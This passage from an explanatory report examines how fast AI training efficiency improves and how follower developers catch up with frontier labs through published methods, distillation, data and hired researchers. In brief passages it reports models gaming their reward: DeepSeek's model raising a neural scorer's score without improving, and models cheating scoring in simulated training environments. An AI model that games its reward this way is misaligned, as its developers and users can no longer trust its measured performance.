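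The critic complained more broadly that a method producing such extreme numbers cannot be reliable. Scher replied that he did not trust the particular numbers either, which is why his interval runs from 2 to 200. He took them as evidence that catch-up is much faster than his earlier estimate of threefold, which was based only on pre-training. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

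Scher and the critic made similar forecasts. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth, but expected such a measurement to overstate real catch-up progress, partly because newer models are better tuned to benchmarks. Scher accepted this as an important limitation.

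Scher and the critic did not settle how to treat reasoning models. Scher counts better reasoning training as an ordinary software improvement. The critic objected that these models replace some training compute with inference compute, so training compute no longer measures the total compute required. The Qwen comparison has this problem, since the newer model produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests and the older one produced 8.5 million. Scher argued that inference costs are usually small for dangerous uses, citing a study in which AI-developed cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. The critic's argument is stronger for ordinary commercial work, where cost matters more.

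### Unknown compute, tuned benchmarks and missing training

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it. The least-compute method is especially vulnerable to errors in these estimates, because one underestimate can set a false record. A few wrong figures in an early version of Scher's analysis raised his result to about 200-fold a year. Scher also left out OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, because he had no good estimate for it. Including it would have made the line at that level less steep.

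Training towards benchmarks would also make software look better than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this by comparing models' capabilities on benchmarks that major developers report with their capabilities on other benchmarks. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test is weaker than it seems because it covered only benchmarks from 2024 onwards and could not detect models tuned equally well to both groups.

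Post-training skews the estimates in opposite directions. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, so they missed the benefits of post-training. Scher's scores include those benefits, but his compute figures generally leave out post-training compute, which he believed was under 10% of pre-training compute for most of his models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. The benefits can be large. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that the first reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on science and mathematics tests. But too few developers disclose post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable yearly rate.

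Distilled models raise a similar problem, because the compute figure for a small model normally leaves out the compute used to train the larger model whose outputs it learned from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled and estimates that the compute needed falls sixfold a year. Including them lowers the estimate to fivefold. Scher saw no reason to exclude them from a measure of catch-up, since developers will ordinarily use existing models to help train new ones. That is reasonable as long as followers can get those models' outputs, but a rate measured under those conditions could be too high for a period when leaders keep their best models to themselves.

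### Developers with different software

In his essay, Ho treats an objection from Parker Whitfill as the most serious threat to his own work. Ho had assumed in one of his papers that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that this is false and that the paper's estimate could therefore be much too high or too low. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If that refers to the exponential rate, threefold progress a year would become a gain of about 13% a year.

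The bias can make software progress look slower or faster than it is. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, the equation attributes some of the software's effect to compute, and software progress looks slower. If developers with worse software compensate by spending more on compute, compute looks less useful than it is, and software progress looks faster.

Mertens and colleagues partly answer this by estimating a separate level of efficiency for each major developer, and still find shared progress of about 3.5-fold a year. Even with this control, though, their result is sensitive to the sample. Applying their formula to the coefficients they report for major developers alone gives a total gain of about 2.2-fold rather than 7.5-fold, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress. For the half of those models with the most compute, the same calculation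 gives about 50-fold.

### Which rate to use

Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he admits that the figure might change from day to day. Newer work has not narrowed this range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools several estimates that cluster around threefold a year. These include the 2024 figure from Ho and colleagues, an estimate from inference prices, and one for image classification, where the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. None of these estimates measures how quickly followers have recently matched frontier models using all the training methods now available.

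For catch-up since 2023, 10 is therefore a more plausible central estimate than 3, but the evidence does not rule out 5 or 20. About 3 remains reasonable for average software progress across the field.

A rate of 10 a year also becomes hard to believe over longer periods. Ho calculates that it would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay whose author says he is no expert on the subject, compares GPT-2 with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 seven years earlier. The essay attributes about sixfold of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold is a little under twofold a year, and some of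 it comes from using chips more fully, which does not reduce the number of operations.

Progress may have sped up since GPT-2. But nanochat also reproduces a model that is very small by current standards, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some software improvements save much more compute at large scale than at small scale. A rate measured among models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may not apply to a developer with only a thousandth of that compute.

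## Whether efficiency gains reach small developers

A better technique can reduce the compute needed for a given capability by the same proportion for every developer, for example by two thirds. This shifts the line on a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. A technique can also make the line steeper, so that the saving grows with the size of the training run. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the shift scale-independent and the steepening scale-dependent in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026).

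The equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, C = k log F + b, shows why this matters to a follower. Suppose a leader has *R* times the follower's training compute and both use the same techniques. The capability gap between them is then

(k log F_leader + b) − (k log F_follower + b) = k log R.

When the leader and the follower both adopt better software, the gap between them stays the same if the software raises *b*, as in the earlier examples, but widens by 20% if it raises the slope *k* by 20%. *A Rosetta Stone* assumes in its main estimate that all progress is in *b*. It acknowledges in an appendix that some may be in *k*, but leaves testing this to future work.

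### The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran such a test for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The yearly rate estimated by Ho and colleagues compounds to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team wanted to know which innovations had produced it.

The researchers started with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. They replaced the modern parts of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, the newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and the newer learning-rate schedule by less than 1.05. Some of the gains overlapped. Reverting four of the changes at once raised the compute needed only 1.33-fold, although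 their separate effects multiply to 3.43-fold. Together, all the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Published estimates for innovations they had not tested accounted for less than another tenfold, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether any of the gains grew with compute. Only the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers did. Most language models before the Transformer were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A Transformer with 2017-style parts improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the later refinements gave about the same proportional gain at every scale tested.

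The other scale-dependent change was a correction to the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With 100 times the compute, a developer would build a model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow equally, by a factor of ten each in this case, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that principle. Kaplan's team had extrapolated from small models and left some parameters out of the count. Their advice was close to right at small scale but got worse as models grew, so the correction improved efficiency very little around 10²⁰ FLOP and nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

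The total efficiency gain over an LSTM, extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, is 21,400-fold. The Transformer contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 91% of the gain.

A developer that never scaled up would have seen much smaller efficiency gains than one at the frontier. Forethought estimates a 155-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 for a developer whose training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1.9-fold a year compared with 3.5-fold at the frontier. Most of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the Transformer. On this account, a small developer that already used Transformers in 2018 gained very little from later algorithms.

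Leading developers also didn't need many new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that differ only in compute. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

### Five orders of magnitude

The evidence for these claims comes from very small training runs, the largest around 10¹⁸ FLOP. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. The conclusions are about models trained with 100,000 times as much compute. Ho points out in his Epoch AI essay that whether a gain depends on scale may itself change with scale.

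A 2026 revision of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lowers the estimated efficiency gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, and shows that the estimate depends heavily on extrapolation. If the difference between the Transformer's slope and the LSTM's is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the estimate ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold with the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17-fold to over two million-fold without that constraint. The same two innovations contribute the most in every case, so the paper is better evidence about which innovations mattered than about how much compute they saved.

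Gundlach and colleagues may also understate scale dependence because they assume a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Forethought cites one later study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, with both gains still growing. Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, probably favours scale as well. It rewards correct answers, so a model too weak to produce any has nothing to learn from. Forethought considers this likely but found no study that measures it cleanly.

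Steeper scaling curves cannot explain all of the progress, though. Ho notes that models improved considerably in the year before his essay while training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Better data

*On the Origin* could not detect gains from data, because its experiments trained every model on the same web text and scored them on how well they predicted more of it. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he describes as practically identical in design to Meta's much older Llama 2 but vastly more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, written to teach the skills that people test. Llama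 2 probably still knows more about obscure old forum posts, but people don't test for that.

Millidge admitted that he was arguing from experience and had little hard evidence. He proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, to see whether the designs or the data made the difference.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Because these gains overlap, the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

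This result is compatible with the MIT one because the podcast's comparison begins in 2019, after the largest gain in *On the Origin*, when every recipe already used a Transformer. The podcast's team also warns against dismissing the work on models, much of which went into keeping very large training runs from failing. Leading developers need that work, even though it saves no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

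Gains from data filtering, by contrast, may be larger at small scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with and without the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but the best with enough compute. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of benefiting from the unfiltered text. Models with 330 million or more parameters, if trained for long enough, did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models also learned from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

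Large developers will eventually outgrow the benefit that small developers get from filtering. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole archive would start to beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 50,000 times the compute that trained GPT-4. Below that scale, filtering helps leading developers too.

At the scales where small developers work, choosing data well seems to cut compute needs by roughly the same factor regardless of model size. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple trained over 500 models on web documents that resembled benchmark questions. Compared with a strong existing filter, the method reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 at every scale from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Small models did best with only the closest 3% of the text, while larger ones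 needed more variety, up to 30%. Some of the gain was narrow, since models aimed at the test benchmarks lost broader abilities. But choosing documents to suit a different, more varied set of benchmarks still matched or beat the existing filter.

### Is data easier to copy than an algorithm?

Public data is easy to copy. The whole 12-fold gain in the podcast's experiment came from datasets that anyone can download, and a developer can use filtered text without understanding how the filter works.

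A small developer can learn a new activation function from one line in a paper, but if it wants the *training environments* that leading companies use, it has to build or buy its own. These are simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks and a program checks the outcome. Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such environments. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* describes close replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, along with questions and worked answers written by doctors and scientists. It puts the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such material, at around $1 billion each.

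A dataset also costs the same regardless of the size of the model trained on it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a leading developer spends $10 billion on compute and $1 billion on data. A smaller developer with a tenth of the compute budget would have to double its total spending to buy the same data. One with a thousandth of the compute budget would spend $10 million on compute and need 100 times that amount for the data.

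Distillation lets followers train capable models with less compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute. Distillation also transfers much of what the leader's model learned from its data without giving followers the data itself.

Older or public data is the easiest to copy, followed by algorithms, and then by the data that now matters most at the frontier. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and attributes most of the progress to wider and better data. If he is right, what leading developers keep private accounts for more of their advantage than the published research suggests.

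### A tenth of the compute, and a thousandth

The slopes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* indicate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers widened the gap between developers of different sizes. In the revised version, the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to F^−0.067 for LSTMs and F^−0.093 for Transformers, where F is training compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have 17% more of this loss than the leader if both used LSTMs, and 24% more if both used Transformers. With a thousandth of the leader's compute, it would have 59% more and 90% more, respectively. These numbers depend on the same long extrapolation as the paper's other results.

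The explanations differ more in the lag they imply. The table uses the earlier lag formula, on the assumption that everyone's compute grows fivefold a year.

| Source of future software progress | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| None: past gains came from scaling up techniques that everyone already has | 17 months | 52 months |
| Algorithms or data that everyone gets, worth threefold a year | 10 months | 31 months |
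| Data that only the leader has, worth threefold a year | 10 months at first, growing by 5 months a year | 31 months at first, growing by 5 months a year |

In the first two cases, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays within a year and a half of the frontier. It has enough compute to benefit from every scale-dependent technique found so far, and if its compute keeps growing, it reaches the leader's present scale in under a year and a half. The main risk to the follower is the leader's private data, which would leave it further behind each year unless it could buy equivalent data or learn from the leader's outputs.

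For a follower with a thousandth of the leader's compute, that gap matters more than any of these factors. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, close to the range of the Apple experiments, so public improvements in data should help this follower a good deal. But even if it got the full 12-fold gain and the leader got none, the leader would still have more than 80 times its effective compute. Reinforcement learning may also work less well on the smaller models it can train. Its best chance of offering a model near the frontier is to start from another developer's open weights, but that would not add a new lineage.

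## How developers reproduce techniques they did not invent

Leading developers keep many of their techniques private, but followers can still learn them. Inventors sometimes publish a paper or code, and developers of open-weight models often release a technical report with the weights. If the inventor publishes nothing, a follower can study how the product behaves and try to work out the technique. It can also hire people who know the technique.

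Simply knowing that a technique works also helps a developer choose which of a dozen uncertain projects to fund. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon matched Roger Bannister after he became the first to run a mile in under four minutes.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1 on 12 September, revealed the central idea behind the model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to improve o1's *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Performance rose steadily with more of this training and with more computation on each question. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

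In the post, OpenAI did not say how it scored the attempts, which algorithm it used or what problems it trained the model on. It published a few sample chains of thought but showed customers only summaries, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

Outsiders had to guess the rest, and many guessed that the method was complicated. *O1 Replication Journey*, a progress report from October 2024, describes building trees of possible reasoning steps and using a second model to score each step. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, published in December 2024, also made search central to its roadmap, along with rewards designed to give the model frequent guidance.

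### What DeepSeek had to find out

DeepSeek's method was simpler. The company's 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes training that starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base version of a model DeepSeek had released in December 2024. DeepSeek gave this model questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

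An algorithm called GRPO then compared each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt *i* earned reward *r_i*, its advantage was

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at each step. If only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

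After 10,400 training steps, the experimental version, R1-Zero, had gone from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME.

The paper also describes problems that OpenAI's announcement would not have helped anyone solve. When DeepSeek used a neural network to score answers, the model tended to find ways to raise its score without improving. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to score reasoning tasks. It still needed neural networks to score responses to open-ended requests, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

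The choice of algorithm also mattered. PPO, the usual alternative to GRPO, normally requires training a second model about as large as the first. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's parameters was set to 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but almost as well when DeepSeek raised it to 1.0. A team that knew only that reinforcement learning worked could easily have tried PPO, got poor results and drawn the wrong conclusion.

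R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make R1 usable, DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of cleaned-up examples and then ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate most of a set of 800,000 training examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

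### How long the copying took

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview's September 2024 release, but DeepSeek built it on earlier work. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out that the company had developed most of the ingredients during 2024, including GRPO, and that a good base model was most of the difficulty. The 130 days are therefore how long a well-prepared follower took, and they exclude the time between OpenAI finishing o1 and announcing it.

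Release dates can overstate the delay as well. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although its first public reasoning model came out five months later. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of that time on something other than working out the technique.

Some OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped indirectly. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure,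 but that other groups' replications suggested the published recipe was good enough on its own. The replications are decent evidence that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's outputs, but they don't show whether the company used them. R1's success also doesn't show whether OpenAI trained o1 the same way.

### What others did with R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights, algorithm, reward rules and many of its training settings. The September 2025 version in *Nature* clarified details of the training data and the cost. It gives the number of mathematics questions (26,000) and programming problems (17,000), for example, but DeepSeek kept the data itself private. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand".

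Other groups began reproducing the method almost at once. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes several of these projects, including Hugging Face's Open-R1, a Hong Kong project that tested the method on small models, and TinyZero, a low-cost version from the University of California, Berkeley. By May there were enough of them for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

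*O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* had already compared seven efforts to reproduce o1 in November 2024, including a preview of R1. Those teams were trying to work out the method, whereas the teams that followed R1 could start from a written one. A group with a few chips could reproduce the technique on a small model and see the same kind of improvement, but it could not reproduce R1's capability because it had no base model of its own as strong as V3.

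### AlphaFold 2

An example from biology shows how much a small team can do with only an outline of a technique. In late 2020, DeepMind revealed that AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had far surpassed earlier methods. Outsiders knew in broad terms that the program compared related protein sequences using attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, and that a single trained system handled every step from sequences to structure. DeepMind had not yet revealed the exact architecture, the loss function or the details of training.

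A small academic team published a program called RoseTTAFold within seven months, on the same day in July 2021 that DeepMind published its full paper. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predictions match true structures, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. RoseTTAFold may have scored about ten points lower because of its smaller training run, the details DeepMind had held back, or both.

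### What the quoted training costs leave out

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train o1 and that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ to train R1. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little extra compute to teach it to reason. If both figures are right, DeepSeek came close to o1's performance with a tenth of the compute.

Nearly all of R1's compute went into its base model, V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Before DeepSeek disclosed its batch size, Epoch AI estimated that the main reinforcement learning stage took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the model made about 500 million attempts. The settings in the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* imply only about 5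 million, so this stage probably took far less compute. The reported cost of turning V3 into R1 was also lower than Epoch AI's estimate, at $294,000 rather than about $1 million.

The better-known figure of $5.6 million is for V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Independent calculations support these numbers, which many people found implausibly low. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours from standard scaling formulas, and Epoch AI considers DeepSeek's numbers, if anything, high for a model of this design.

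DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is credible as the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and other overheads.

Even a developer that already has a recipe needs more computing time than one clean run would take. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open American model, describes about 56 days of work on 1,024 H100 chips, or nearly 1.4 million chip-hours. To choose a learning rate for one stage of post-training, the developers ran four candidates on 256 chips each for 36 hours, using almost 37,000 chip-hours. In another stage, a set of runs that should have taken about 18 hours took several days because the cluster was unstable.

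### How much experimentation copying saves

Developers that reproduce others' techniques can potentially save the most on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three developers spent on the training runs that produced released models. The developers used the rest of their R&D compute for smaller experiments, synthetic data, models they never released and other research.

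| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

A follower that knew exactly what to do could, in principle, pay only for the final training run. If it would otherwise have divided its spending as OpenAI did, this would save about nine tenths of its R&D compute budget. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai, the two Chinese companies, comes close to spending only on final runs. The share of R&D compute spending that went to final runs was 2.4 times OpenAI's at MiniMax and 1.3 times OpenAI's at Z.ai.

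MiniMax's advantage may be smaller than it looks. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's total spending falls to about 12%. This adjustment overcorrects, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research, but it shows that a comparison of three companies can establish little.

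The OpenAI figure is rough too. Epoch AI derived it from reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and from guesses about the size of OpenAI's training runs. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share would be higher at all three companies if it were measured in operations rather than dollars.

The same shares give a rough idea of what DeepSeek's published costs omit. Final training for V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. DeepSeek would have spent about $26 million on R&D compute if it divided its spending as MiniMax did, or about $48 million if it divided it as Z.ai did.

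Followers keep paying for experiments partly because a technique that works for one model needs adjustment for another. *Olmo 3* reports that the theory of reinforcement learning for language models is still weak, so its developers had to run several experiments to find good settings for each base model. Followers also pursue ideas of their own, as DeepSeek did with GRPO. Copying also takes time, even when it saves money. In an example from Epoch AI, a follower understands a leader's new method on the day of its release but needs three months to train a model with it, while the leader continues to improve.

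Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower copy that model's abilities without reproducing its training, and it works especially well when the outputs include the model's reasoning. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to turn Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models into capable reasoners, which helps explain why OpenAI hides its models' chains of thought. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can bring a follower close to a leader's broad capabilities with several times less compute, and that the savings on narrow skills can be much larger. Smaller models retain less of the original's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, while its distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A follower that wants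 strong reasoning across many kinds of work will probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

### Who still publishes

Leading developers have become harder to copy because they disclose less about their models. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail but said almost nothing about GPT-4 four years later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks the wider change using Epoch AI's list of notable models. In 2020, developers released the training code for about as many of these models as they withheld it for. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of 95 and made it open source for only 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training dataset size or training time for several of their largest models.

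Several Chinese developers disclose much more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, compares what developers report about their models. DeepSeek reported the cost of V3 and the number of training tokens, chips and chip-hours. MiniMax reported that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost about $530,000. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, also an open-weight model, the guide lists the chip-hours but not the number of tokens or chips.

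Open weights reveal a model's architecture, whatever else the developer withholds. Epoch AI used the configuration file to check that about 653 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters belong to the specialised sub-networks that the model switches between. But the files don't show which data the developer chose or which experiments failed, so a detailed report can still save work for anyone reproducing the model.

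Leading developers can use these reports too. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to that point. OpenAI could read most of R1's training method on the day DeepSeek released it, whereas DeepSeek had learned little more from o1's announcement than that large-scale reinforcement learning worked.

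## How researchers who change employers carry know-how

A follower that cannot work out a technique from papers and products can hire someone who has already used it. Much of what that person brings is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by doing the work and that papers do not convey. A well-known study traced how tacit knowledge about a laser spread.

### The TEA laser

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got one to work above about half that. The equipment for this transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser was not especially expensive, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later interviewed staff at five North American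 laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved. Collins mapped twelve of these transfers, four of which involved someone moving for a long period.

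Some authors held details back on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article gave "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But often the people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One laser depended on a property of its transformer that physicists then thought insignificant, and a Canadian researcher noticed this only because of his earlier experience. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible, but two others built working lasers with less precise electrodes, one by filing them roughly by hand and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

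In a later Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins says that nobody built a working laser without spending time in a laboratory that already had one. The 1974 paper makes a weaker claim, since it counts telephone calls as well as visits and leaves open the possibility that a laboratory could reinvent the device without help.

The delay can be much longer than it was for the laser. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat them, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge.

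### What papers leave out about training models

AI developers have sometimes succeeded where the laser builders failed. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model when OpenAI had published little more than the fact that reinforcement learning worked. Software is also easier to copy than a laser, because a downloaded program contains exactly the instructions its author wrote. But DeepSeek had already trained several large models, and Collins found that laboratories with more relevant expertise needed fewer visits. Tacit knowledge should therefore matter most to a developer that has never done a large training run.

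Developers seldom publish their failed experiments, so a recruit who remembers them can save a new employer a lot of money. In 2024, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. If a new developer would otherwise spend in the same proportion, and its recruits' knowledge of dead ends let it avoid half of that other spending, its total would fall from $10.40 to $5.70 per dollar of final training, a saving of 45%. The one-half figure is only an illustration, and much of OpenAI's other spending went on useful things such as synthetic data, but even a smaller saving would cover some very large salaries.

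Keeping a large run stable also takes experience. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, the model's error jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the engineers fed them to the model from a different starting point, so bad data alone did not explain the problem. The remedy worked even though no one fully understood why. Google published this remedy, but a team that has been through several large runs will know others.

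Mixing data is similar. A developer must decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary web text to use, and when. In the Apple experiments described earlier, larger models needed a wider variety of text than small ones, so a mix that works in a test on a small model can be wrong for the final run. Someone who has already chosen data for a model about the same size as the final one at least knows where to start.

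Training environments need tasks that the model can sometimes solve and scoring that it cannot cheat. Other developers can take warning from DeepSeek's trouble with neural-network scorers, but they cannot learn from it how a model will cheat in a simulated office or online shop. People who have watched models do this are more likely to spot the loopholes. The evidence for this is weaker than Collins's evidence on lasers, because it consists of examples rather than interviews with everyone who tried to build one.

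### Developers founded by people who left a leader

If employees carry what is needed to reach the frontier, the companies they start should reach it. The table lists some of the best-funded of these companies.

| Developer | Where founders had worked | Money raised | Time to first model | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Tens of billions of dollars, then a stock-market listing | About 2 years | At the frontier |
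| Mistral | Google DeepMind, Meta | Over $1 billion | 5 months | About 20 ECI points in mid-2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | OpenAI | $7 billion to $8 billion | None after 2 years | Unknown |
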